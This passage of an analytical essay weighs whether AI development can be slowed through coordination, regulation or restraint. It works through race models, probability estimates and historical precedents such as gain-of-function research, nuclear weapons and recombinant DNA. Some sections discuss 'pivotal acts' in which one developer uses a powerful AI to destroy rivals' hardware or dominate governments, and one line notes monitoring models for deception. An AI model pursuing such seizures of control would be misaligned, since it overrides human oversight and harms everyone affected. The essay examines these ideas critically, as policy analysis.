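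Yudkowsky wanted companies to publish less for the same reason. In the chat, he described how a result becomes public in stages. A company finds it privately, then announces it, then publishes a paper explaining it, then the code, then the trained model. He argued that each stage saves followers time. If a developer kept publishing until its system was plainly about to become an AGI, nearly all the ingredients would be public, and the next group would need perhaps three months to catch up. He also thought a firm couldn't rely on secrecy if 150 employees knew the secret, because some of them would reveal it in casual conversation.

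The argument depends heavily on the two-year figure, which Yudkowsky didn't derive from anything. In the list he also wrote of rivals catching up in six months or three years. If the gap were fifteen years, the first developer would have much longer to align its system, and governments would have time to build institutions. Controlling hardware is also less hopeless than the list implies. He accepted elsewhere that governments might more feasibly control the supply of processors for AI training if only a few places could make them. Chips already in wide use still wear out, and someone has to make the replacements.

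One reader of the chat transcript disputed that a single careless group could end the world. This commenter argued that Russia has thousands of geniuses and an army, yet probably could not conquer the planet. An AI only somewhat more capable than people would depend on them for electricity and hardware, and other countries would intervene if they saw one state's AI racing ahead. Another commenter replied that the conquistadors fought one another during their conquests and still imposed their will on populations thousands of times larger, partly by recruiting local allies. In the terms of the 2008 chapter, they disagreed about whether AI safety needs unanimity or only a majority. If other groups can contain one bad AI, laws that most developers obey would help a lot.

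In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky also argued that a local strategy could now succeed only if the first developer used its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an unsafe one. His example was destroying all the world's graphics processors, which he said he did not actually advocate. He thought that any AI powerful enough for such an act would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch proposed instead that many people and institutions change the world's course through many separate acts. Critch granted that this would require more coordination, but thought it might be more practical and involve less extreme risks than one act by one group. It isn't obvious that his plan was less realistic than Yudkowsky's, which needed a technical feat that Yudkowsky himself considered out of reach.

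When Yudkowsky passed on Critch's warning about self-fulfilling pessimism, he added that his own pessimism was about the stage when the technology had spread beyond the top few developers. He urged anyone who would rather not destroy the world to team up with DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, or whoever else was ahead, without being "too picky". He was therefore asking the leading companies to coordinate, even though he doubted it would be enough. But he had many readers, and any who took from him only that coordination was hopeless had a reason not to try. A later essay, *The problem of graceful deference*, suggests that his influence led people working on the risk to put too much into technical research.

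### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had studied an earlier stage, before anyone has built the AI. They used a mathematical model to show that rivalry can make developers careless even when every one of them understands the danger. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
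- s is the level of safety precautions a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- e is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.
- µ is the importance of skill. When µ is low, a team can overtake more skilful rivals by skimping on precautions.

The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first. With probability s the AI works, and the winner gets 1 while each of the others gets 1 − e. Otherwise it causes a disaster and everyone gets 0.

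Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. Suppose one team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that event it now runs an additional risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

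s = µ/(en).

At that point, called a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. None of the teams wants this outcome, even though each is responding sensibly to the others.

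Setting µ = 1 in the formulas for all three information scenarios gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Teams (n) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every case, and removes it entirely between two teams that know nothing about their capabilities. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.8 takes precautions of 0.8, while one ahead by 0.2 takes only 0.2, because the runner-up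 could otherwise overtake it by being less careful.

More teams can also lower the risk, but only in some circumstances. Going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent if each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5, and skill matters a lot (µ = 5). Only weak teams take risks in that scenario, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

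Armstrong and colleagues still favored coordination. They recommended building trust between nations, merging teams, sharing discoveries, and making agreements that would move the teams away from the equilibrium. They summed up their advice as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They also noted that secrecy about capabilities reduces risk in their model but can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Yudkowsky's wish for closed research has the same drawback.

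The model's assumptions are more hopeful than Yudkowsky's view in one important way, because a team can always choose s = 1 and be perfectly safe. He thought nobody knew how to do that, whatever they were willing to give up. The race in the model also ends when one team wins, so it leaves out the groups that arrive two years later. Real developers may judge the danger less accurately than the model's teams do. A team that wrongly believes its AI can't cause a disaster sees no harm in cutting corners, and will cut more of them than the equilibrium predicts.

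On the LessWrong discussion page *AI arms race*, commenters proposed further changes. They suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world at all, in which case precautions don't always slow them down. They also suggested adding a government regulator. If an ideal regulator forced every team to choose s of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10 percent, however many teams raced. But to enforce the rule, the regulator would have to measure s, which nobody knew how to do for a very capable system.

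### Five developers for five years

A simpler calculation shows how strongly Yudkowsky's argument depends on the number of developers. Suppose that five developers could each build a dangerous AI, and that each has a 95 percent chance of holding back in any given year, independently of the others and of what happened before. The probability that all five hold back for five years is 0.95^25, or about 28 percent, so at least one will probably build it. The probability that all hold back rises to about 60 percent with two developers and 77 percent with one.

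Each of the five developers would need about a 99.6 percent chance of holding back each year to raise their combined figure to 90 percent. Even that would not be enough for long if proliferation continued. Suppose there is one capable developer in the first year and the number doubles annually. If each has a 95 percent chance of holding back in any given year, the chance that all of them do so for five years is about 20 percent. Over the next five years, the number of developers grows from 32 to 512, and the chance that they all hold back is practically zero. This is what Yudkowsky meant by saying that restraint delays the deadline without lifting it.

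The assumption that developers act independently also has a large effect. If each of five developers has a 95 percent chance of holding back in any year, but either all of them hold back or none do, the chance that all of them hold back for five years rises from 28 percent to 77 percent, the same as for a single developer. If no two ever fail to hold back in the same year, it falls to about 24 percent. Assuming independence therefore gives an answer close to the most pessimistic one possible with these yearly odds. Developers who are subject to the same law, buy chips from the same few suppliers and read about the same accidents will not behave independently, and a treaty is largely an attempt to make them act together.

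Enforcement changes the result just as much. If inspectors caught and stopped four out of five attempts to break the agreement, each developer's yearly chance of succeeding would drop from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the chance of getting through five years without a successful violation would rise from 28 percent to 78 percent. But the inspectors would also need to keep the number of developers small, because with enough developers a successful violation would eventually become likely again.

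The risk that someone will run an unsafe AI grows with the number of developers, even if they aren't rivals. If five developers with the same goals each judge separately whether their AI is safe, and each has a 5 percent chance of mistaking an unsafe one for a safe one, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will run an unsafe AI. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse, because when anyone can act alone, the most optimistic member of the group decides for everybody. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, showed that when the agents are identical, their best strategies are also Nash equilibria, so if they all adopted a suitably cautious rule, none would gain by abandoning it. This result is encouraging for a few developers with shared aims, but much less so for a mixture of companies, spies and hobbyists.

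### The lesson of COVID

All these calculations depend on someone's estimate of the yearly odds. Many people hoped that a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI incident, would move governments or companies to act. In October 2022 Soares replied that the world had just had a comparable shock in another field and that governments had largely ignored it. He considered this the best available evidence about governments.

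His example was gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, typically to study how they might evolve. In early 2021 he had been advising people who worried about AI to put everything they could into improving governments' handling of biological risk, as practice for AI. If governments couldn't agree to ban this research after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, he said, they would not manage the much harder case of AI. By late 2022 governments had neither banned the research globally nor taken any better measure on a similar scale, and they were still funding it.

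He had good grounds for calling AI harder. Governments fund many of the laboratories, so they could stop much of the research by withdrawing funding. By his account, the research had little support beyond a few scientists who found it interesting and thought it might help. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

He overstated how little governments had done, though. As Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, described, the US health department already had a framework of principles for deciding whether to fund research on enhanced pathogens, including one about using alternative experiments instead. Soares was right that this was not a ban. (The United States later took up the subject again in an executive order, which Wain-Hobson, in *Biosomething*, discusses.)

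Several commenters thought his argument drew too much from one case. One said that governments are large and strange enough to be competent at a hard task and incompetent at an easier one, and suggested keeping perhaps a 10 percent hope of sane behaviour on AI. Invented numbers can illustrate how much the evidence should count. If governments capable of restraining AI had a 60 percent chance of banning gain-of-function research by 2022, and other governments had a 20 percent chance, then someone who was initially 20 percent confident that governments were capable should drop to about 11 percent on seeing no ban. That is a substantial drop, but the person's initial confidence still matters more than the evidence from the pandemic.

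Other commenters listed cases in which governments had acted: repairing computer systems before 2000, the American programme to secure former Soviet weapons, asteroid tracking, and the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. One defender of Soares answered that he considered AGI a much harder problem than any of these. On that view, governments would have to perform better than any government ever had, and COVID was probably the last good chance to see whether outsiders could get them to do so. This makes the dispute partly about alignment again, because someone who thinks a few ordinary regulations would be enough doesn't need governments to do anything unprecedented.

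It was also unclear how hard anyone had tried. Soares wrote that "despite valiant effort" people had achieved "approximately nothing", but one commenter noted that nobody in the discussion had named a campaign that failed. That commenter had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and concluded that influencing government was easy and neglected. In the United States, Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending bill, and a commenter who knew the episode blamed a lack of grassroots support and a lobby too weak to protect the money. Another commenter said that campaigners outside this circle normally expect a significant reform to take six to ten years. That would explain the lack of results by 2022 without implying that governments can't learn. But a reform that takes that long would not fit within Yudkowsky's two-year gap unless the campaign started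 long before AGI arrived.

Some readers thought Soares was wrong to judge warning shots by whether governments would respond. They thought an incident might persuade the leading companies to spend more on safety or delay a release, even if no government acted. Those companies are the small group whose cooperation Yudkowsky had considered possible.

### Nuclear weapons as a harder case

The most substantial counterexample was the slow spread of nuclear weapons. A commenter guessed that slowing it had been much harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because states had far stronger reasons to want a bomb than scientists had to run these experiments. If governments succeeded at the harder task but failed at the easier one, their failure over COVID is weaker evidence of how they would deal with AI.

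Another commenter replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and had enough influence over their allies to stop many of them. Chemical weapons were also easier to ban because they had lost most of their value in wars between major powers. Someone recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg summarising his work on the subject by saying that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", which is not the case for AI because it is useful and makes money.

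A participant in the thread quoted Yudkowsky's own comparison with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky listed features that helped contain them: not every country could mine uranium, centrifuges were difficult to build outside developed countries, and a few great powers had no interest in further proliferation. He compared AGI to a bomb that produced more gold as its owners turned it up, until at some unpredictable point it ignited the atmosphere. He said he would be a lot more cheerful if more powerful AGI brought no additional wealth, if it depended on hardware alone, and if "the button on AGIs that destroyed the world was clearly labeled".

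People could partly change two of those three differences. Better tests might help developers tell which systems would be catastrophic, and secrecy might slow the spread of software methods. But nobody can remove the profit, which gives each developer a reason to keep going even when it has no hostility toward its rivals.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a question similar to Soares's in reply to someone who had suggested that an AI organisation could prompt governments to act by demonstrating what AI can do. He asked how this would lead governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI when the world hadn't even banned gain-of-function research. The question was popular, and another reader complained of finding no answer to it in the discussion. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked for an account that explained both why governments still funded such experiments and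 why they would respond helpfully to AGI.

One reply was that nobody could have provided such an account for nuclear weapons in 1945 either. John von Neumann thought about the subject as hard as anyone, yet his advice, if followed, might have led the United States to start a nuclear war. The absence of a model is therefore weak evidence that an outcome won't happen, though it also gives no reason to expect it. Another commenter offered part of the explanation Byrnes wanted. COVID was terrible for people but mostly made states stronger relative to everyone else, so states had little reason to fear the research. They might, however, see AI as a threat to their own power. This commenter expected governments to react to AI and thought people could still influence whether the reaction would be helpful or harmful.

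The United States had already reacted by beginning to deny China the chips used to train AI, at considerable cost. A participant in the thread argued that this alone put AI in a different category from gain-of-function research. The policy showed that a government was willing to interfere with the supply of hardware, which Yudkowsky treats as being everywhere in his fourth item. But the US government was trying to hold back a competitor while its own companies carried on. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, reducing the number of teams helps and increasing the enmity between them hurts, so a policy that does both could help or hurt overall.

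## The reply that restraint was possible and had hardly been tried

Katja Grace thought that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down before giving it much thought. In December 2022 she published "Let's think about slowing down AI", which replied to their objections. Some of her replies answered an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who feared that slowing down would hand the lead to less careful developers. Grace thought the first guess about whether to try slowing some AI research should be "a strong 'probably'", but she had no firm view on any particular measure. She used "slowing down" to mean reducing the overall speed of progress, moving effort from riskier to safer work, or stopping whole categories of work until people could be confident they were safe.

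### The double standard

Grace wrote that people who feared AI had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike machine that would protect everyone from worse machines, and had found it very hard. When somebody then suggested trying to stop people from building the worse machines, they answered that getting so many people to cooperate was unrealistic. She found this strange in a field where "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts". If Yudkowsky had taken the same attitude to alignment in 2005, she wrote, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

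Grace suspected that people were treating every force as either zero or unlimited. They dismissed a halt because it could not last forever, or a regulation because it would miss one dangerous project. Yudkowsky's argument that restraint only postpones the deadline is open to this criticism, because a postponement may still be worth having. Alignment research could continue in the meantime. Grace added that governments that could not work together might be replaced by ones that could, and that public opinion might shift as fast as it did in February 2020, when people began to take COVID seriously. A frightened public might grant more time. If each year of delay had a one-in-three chance of leading to another, a single year would produce a year and a half of delay on average.

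None of this proves that restraint would work. Both projects may be hopeless, and someone may have good reasons to think one is more hopeless than the other. But anyone who spends a career on a project that is unlikely to succeed should at least compare its odds with those of the alternatives. A few alignment researchers had begun to do that earlier in 2022.

### The alternative of acting alone

They compared restraint with a pivotal act by a single developer. Critch wrote in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured such an act. By his account, they argued that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

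Critch accepted the first two steps but denied that the third followed, because the developer doesn't have to do everything itself. On the way to AGI, it would probably build other systems with surprising abilities. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and they could then help regulate the technology.

Critch also thought the plan would do harm years before anyone carried it out. A company that meant to sabotage its rivals would need employees who were comfortable with sabotage, and it would have trouble getting them to trust one another. Some would leave and reveal the plan. The rivals would then fear for their property, and perhaps for their safety, and would hurry to finish first. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would raise the enmity between teams. Critch wanted humanity to have some means of shutting down hardware in an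 emergency, but he didn't want AI developers to prepare it.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued that a company strong enough to restrict the world's supply of powerful computers could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would notice and respond. He thought that preferring this route to ordinary political influence required extreme confidence about how governments behave, and he didn't think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to justify it. He agreed that a policy restricting powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thought its chances were much better than the chance Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

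This comparison is awkward for pessimists, because the gloomier they are about alignment, the less promising a policy has to be to compete with it. Yudkowsky could reply that even a successful policy would only postpone the danger. Christiano wasn't optimistic about governments either. He wrote that not building powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller. In 2019 he had given roughly even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID had lowered his confidence.

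John Wentworth, by contrast, argued in a discussion headed *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* that one group acting alone was much more likely to succeed than the major governments acting together. Critch objected that Wentworth was ignoring the harm done by years of intending to act. Wentworth answered that aiming for an act by one group raised the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react to the intention. Another participant asked what the developer was supposed to do the day after melting everyone's graphics processors, since governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the factories. It would then have to defeat every army on Earth or, in effect, become the world government. Somebody suggested AI propaganda or hard-to-eradicate nanomachines, but admitted that neither was meant as a realistic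 plan. Without a worked example of an act that one group could carry out, it is hard to see the basis for Wentworth's estimate.

Yudkowsky thought Critch was the one being vague. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch had imagined an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with devices that would disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Different states and companies would each install parts of it. Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all the graphics processors to be frank about how frightening such measures are. His objection to the immune system was fair, but it has less force against the smaller measures on Grace's list, such as funders moving money to safer research, chipmakers choosing their customers, or laboratories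 agreeing in advance on what would make them pause.

### Technologies that caution slowed

Grace denied that slowing a technology would be a radical step. She listed technologies that she guessed were valuable but that people had pursued much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They included nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

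She added that small obstacles can delay even a technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. She reasoned that economic forces must be weaker than people suppose if so much demand could go unmet for eleven years.

Her list shows that restraint happens, but it can't show how often it succeeds, because it leaves out technologies that people tried and failed to slow. The cases also differ considerably from AI.

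One of her examples is recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments, and most complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with precautions graded by risk, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year. By 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Scientists had stopped valuable work voluntarily and without a treaty, but most of it for only about seven months, and an industry developed within the decade. This is an encouraging precedent for a short pause with agreed conditions for resuming, but it is little evidence of whether a long halt could hold. The biologists also had two advantages over AI researchers. They could name the experiments that worried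 them, and public funders paid for much of the work and could attach conditions to the money.

Editing the genes of human embryos fits Grace's argument better. Many countries have avoided it without an explicit agreement, even though, she argued, it could make them more competitive. When the scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, researchers in many countries condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm was real, and China enforced it against its own citizen. But a country would have to wait about twenty years for any economic return from edited children, whereas a company can start selling an AI model at once. The norm also failed to stop He, and the world learned about the twins largely because he wanted credit. Punishment afterward would not help if a single violation could end the world,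 as Yudkowsky expected with AI.

### Why a race may not be a prisoner's dilemma

Grace's most original argument was that a machine likely to kill its maker gives nobody a reason to race. She compared three games between two players, each of whom can build or hold back. Building costs 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In what she called the suicide race, if anyone builds, both players lose everything they have, which is 10 units each. The third game is an even chance of one or the other. These are the results for one player:

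| This player | The other player | Arms race | Suicide race | Even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Holds back | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if both had held back. In the suicide race, building is always the worse choice. In the third game, each player wants to match the other, so both holding back and both building are stable outcomes, because neither player would gain by changing course alone.

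With these numbers, a player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 percent, never build if it is above 90 percent, and copy the other player in between. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up. The most obvious one to change is the value for extinction, which most people would consider far worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold drops from 45 percent to about 8 percent, so holding back together becomes stable at much lower levels of risk.

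The change also affects how much the players have to trust each other. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, a player should hold back if there is at least an 8 percent chance that the other will. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the player needs to be 80 percent sure that the other will hold back. Developers therefore need much less trust to restrain themselves if they are convinced of the danger than if they think it merely possible.

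The outcome depends on how likely the players think catastrophe is. Grace reported that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, and took this as a sign that researchers would welcome caution. In the revised game, though, that range includes the threshold of 8 percent, so some of those researchers would hold back if others did and some would build regardless. One commenter objected that her table also left out most of what attracts people to AI. In the commenter's experience, policymakers and researchers expected large benefits, found the risks speculative, and feared what rival countries would do. If a builder who avoided catastrophe also gained 20 units of new wealth, the threshold would rise to about 22 percent. The argument is sound for people who share Grace's worries but gives others no reason to stop.

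Grace also built a model for people who thought the danger was small and the rival untrustworthy. In it, unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival spends everything on speed, and a developer that works only on safety has no chance of winning. The developer's safety work is half as useful to the rival as to the developer itself. Under her other assumptions, the developer should still put everything into safety, because getting the likely winner halfway to a safe system is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. This result depends heavily on the rival using the research. Grace described her models as flawed in many ways and claimed only that the right choice isn't obvious, which is enough to undermine a confident belief in racing.

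### Cooperation without a world government

Grace thought the word "coordination" made people picture a treaty signed by every country and kept against everyone's interest, but much coordinated behaviour works differently. The whole world avoids eating sand because nearly everyone can see that it's a bad idea. Almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, though many people find them beautiful, because it would look odd. Other norms survive because people punish those who break them, as well as those who don't join in the punishment. AI research could lose support in any of these ways, or countries could separately pass similar laws because they all fear losing power to machines.

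One weakness of her everyday examples, such as not eating sand, is that nobody could make money by being the exception. Her objection to the way people reasoned about China was stronger. If the United States would restrain AI were it not afraid that China would go ahead, then China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to agree. People who considered only what Americans could do were overlooking that option.

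For companies, the more useful account of cooperation was three years old. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when competing developers, all of whom would prefer safer systems, can avoid pushing each other into carelessness. All three worked with OpenAI. They named five conditions that help:

- Developers trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if they all cooperate.
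- A developer that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A developer that cheats alone doesn't gain much.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Each of these conditions has a counterpart in Grace's games. Making extinction worse for the players strengthens the last condition, which is why it reduced the trust they needed. Unlike in the games, people can work on the conditions one at a time. Askell and colleagues suggested correcting false beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to higher standards.

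They also pointed out that drug companies value speed too, yet don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They attributed this to regulation, liability and the market, which make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. On this account, a reckless race comes from competition combined with weak rules, and governments can change the rules. They acknowledged that if progress is very fast, developers may choose only once whether to cooperate, and so lose the incentive of having to deal with each other again. The cooperation they had in mind was also fairly mild, since companies would keep a minimum level of safety and compete on everything else.

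Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, thought that technical researchers could make cooperation easier. They began from a premise much like Yudkowsky's, that soon after somebody learns to make one powerful AI serve one person, other people will want a share in controlling it and other groups will want to copy it. Yudkowsky concluded that restraint would fail, whereas Critch and Krueger concluded that researchers should prepare for a world of many owners and many AI systems. Their 29 proposed lines of research include methods for several parties to share control over whether a system runs. These methods could weaken the incentive to race, because a group with some say over its rival's AI has less to fear from the rival's success.

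Critch and Krueger declined to predict whether people would show restraint. As a reason for pessimism, they cited the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading programs sent the American stock market into a sudden plunge. They wrote that the most useful pessimism is "one that renders its own predictions invalid by preventing them". As a reason for hope, they cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to stop producing chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which came only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. That would still be far too slow if a second developer were one or two years behind the first.

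In *AI coordination needs clear wins*, posted around the start of September 2022, Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, observed that people had put a lot of effort into getting the big laboratories to cooperate, with few results. One explanation was that they hadn't asked for anything specific. He thought many of them were mistakenly saving their influence for the moment when it would matter most. Research on American presidents had found that a president who gets a bill through Congress gains influence for the next one. Hubinger therefore wanted small, definite agreements first and larger ones later. A week later he proposed one, asking the laboratories to monitor their models for a particular form of deception, without insisting on a highly public or legally binding promise. The parallel with presidents is loose, and he acknowledged that a failed attempt reduces influence. Still, if he was right,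 the shortage of agreements by 2022 was weak evidence that agreements were impossible.

### What a slowdown might store up

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought a slowdown could make the eventual danger worse. Suppose governments stop companies from training larger models while chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Unused potential then builds up, which people in the field call an overhang. When the restriction ends or somebody evades it, AI could improve in one sudden jump instead of many small steps, giving people less chance to notice and fix problems.

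The jump could be large. If the same money buys twice as much computing power every two years, and better methods halve the computing power needed every year, a developer could do 64 times as much with the same budget after a four-year pause. Without the pause, the same increase would have come gradually.

This objection applies mainly to a slowdown that limits training but lets chips and methods keep improving. A pause that also covered chip production and research into methods would leave less progress stored up for when it ended, and governments could lift a limit on training in stages so that developers had to advance in small steps. Some improvements in methods also come from experience with large models, so a pause in training would slow them. One later commenter argued that people who raise the objection are claiming that a side effect of delay outweighs the delay itself, and that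 they should have to show this for the measure in question, which seems reasonable. But a restriction is most likely to last long enough to do good if it is narrow and cheap, and a narrow restriction leaves chips and methods free to improve.

Grace had anticipated part of this. She granted that faster progress now might make later progress smoother, and that if people can slow AI only so much, it might be better to save the delay for when safety researchers have more advanced systems to study. She knew of no decisive analysis and thought these questions could go either way. Shah's other reasons for his view were that a slowdown would probably burden careful companies most and that his own limited time was better spent making AI safe.

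Miles Brundage doubted that all of Grace's examples were slowdowns. He would have used the term only for measures that reduce how fast AI capabilities improve anywhere in the world, whether or not those capabilities are used. Restricting access to computing power might qualify, but agreeing on good practices, warning the public or being careful about releasing a finished model might not, and people were already doing many of those things. He thought much of her essay was a good defence of AI policy in general, not of slowing down in particular.

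A reader asked whether more careful releases would reduce funding and so slow progress anyway. Brundage answered that companies had so far made chips cheaper mostly for other reasons, such as video games, and that Google treated DeepMind as a long-term investment. He accepted that this could change. He also thought that safety work was limited mainly by a lack of good ideas and people to carry them out, so companies could do a lot more of it without slowing down much.

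If Brundage was right, the title of Grace's essay overstated how neglected her subject was, since people were already working on some forms of restraint. But he agreed that relatively few were working on slowing AI down as he more narrowly defined it, which was the part she most wanted people to consider.

### Four people who could pause

In 2022, Grace guessed that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for "a decent slow-down", though she admitted that she had little evidence. She returned to the idea on 7 April 2026 in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), naming four leaders of AI companies who say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. She asked what exactly would stop them if they met and decided that they wanted a mutual pause, and whether anyone thought they couldn't win over the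 other people they needed or work out how to check that everybody was complying. One of the people they would need is the leader of China, and she asked whether the trouble was that none of the four had his phone number, that he wouldn't talk, or that they had nothing he wanted.

The essay is very short and consists mostly of questions, but answering them requires pessimists to say which step would fail. One possible answer is international coordination. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* places the hardest problems there and is comparatively hopeful about regulation within a country. It also notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which would help governments enforce an agreement. Another possible answer is that the four leaders are accountable to investors and would be agreeing to stop competing on the product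 itself, which goes well beyond the shared safety standards that Askell and colleagues had proposed.

The largest difficulty is that the four must first decide they want to pause. In 2022, Grace hoped that good information might be enough, because people who understood the danger would avoid AI as they avoid eating sand. By her account in 2026, four of the best-informed people in the world were warning of the danger and building AI anyway. They may not believe their warnings, or they may think the benefits are worth the risk. In either case, a meeting would change little. It may also be that each of them would stop if he could count on the others, and they are stuck in the worse of the two stable outcomes in her third game. In that case they lack an agreement they can trust, and Grace didn't think they had tried very hard to get one.

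## The fear that early regulation and public alarm would backfire

Some people who doubted that restraint would work also thought that trying it would do harm. They feared that legislators might write rules before anyone understood the technology, and then be unable to repeal them. Governments might respond to public fear by racing to build AGI themselves. Restrictions might slow only the careful developers, and a campaign against AI companies might alienate safety researchers' allies there. Alignment researchers stated some of these fears under their own names, but many of the fullest statements came from a funder, a blogger and a panel of mainstream computer scientists.

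### Rules written too early

In September 2016 Stanford University published the first report of its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Its 17 authors, most of them computer scientists, considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030 and concluded that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one use to another. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an essay in the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, endorsed this conclusion.

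The panel wanted separate rules for separate industries. Self-driving cars show why it worried about definitions. American road rules assumed that every car has a driver, so the federal safety agency had to decide whether software could count as one, and it decided that software could. If the agency had insisted on a human driver, the rules might have kept self-driving cars off the road however safe they were.

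But new technology could also make the panel's own advice outdated. Rules for each industry suit a program that does one job. A language model such as GPT-3, which appeared four years later, can draft a contract, answer a medical question or write computer code, so a government that had followed the panel's advice closely would have had trouble deciding which regulator was responsible for it. The panel was probably right that early rules can rest on the wrong categories, but it was too confident that AI should be regulated by industry.

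The panel also expected AI to advance gradually and to do a lot of good. In AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, it warned that "scare-mongering" could turn people against beneficial technology. The panel's conclusion depended partly on this optimism, so someone who thinks AI might kill everyone can't simply adopt it.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy took the possibility of catastrophe seriously but still opposed early regulation. His 2016 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained why the funder was making the subject a priority. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had. But he thought regulation at that time would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it could slow down systems that posed few risks and did significant good, or drive research underground or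 abroad.

Karnofsky also thought that efforts to publicise the danger had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which made bad regulation more likely. He worried that paying people to think about how others might misuse AI would give them an incentive to attract as much attention as possible. He was still willing to fund policy analysis because he saw premature regulation as "already a live risk". He thought keeping quiet would not prevent it, and good analysts could argue against it if their work supported that conclusion.

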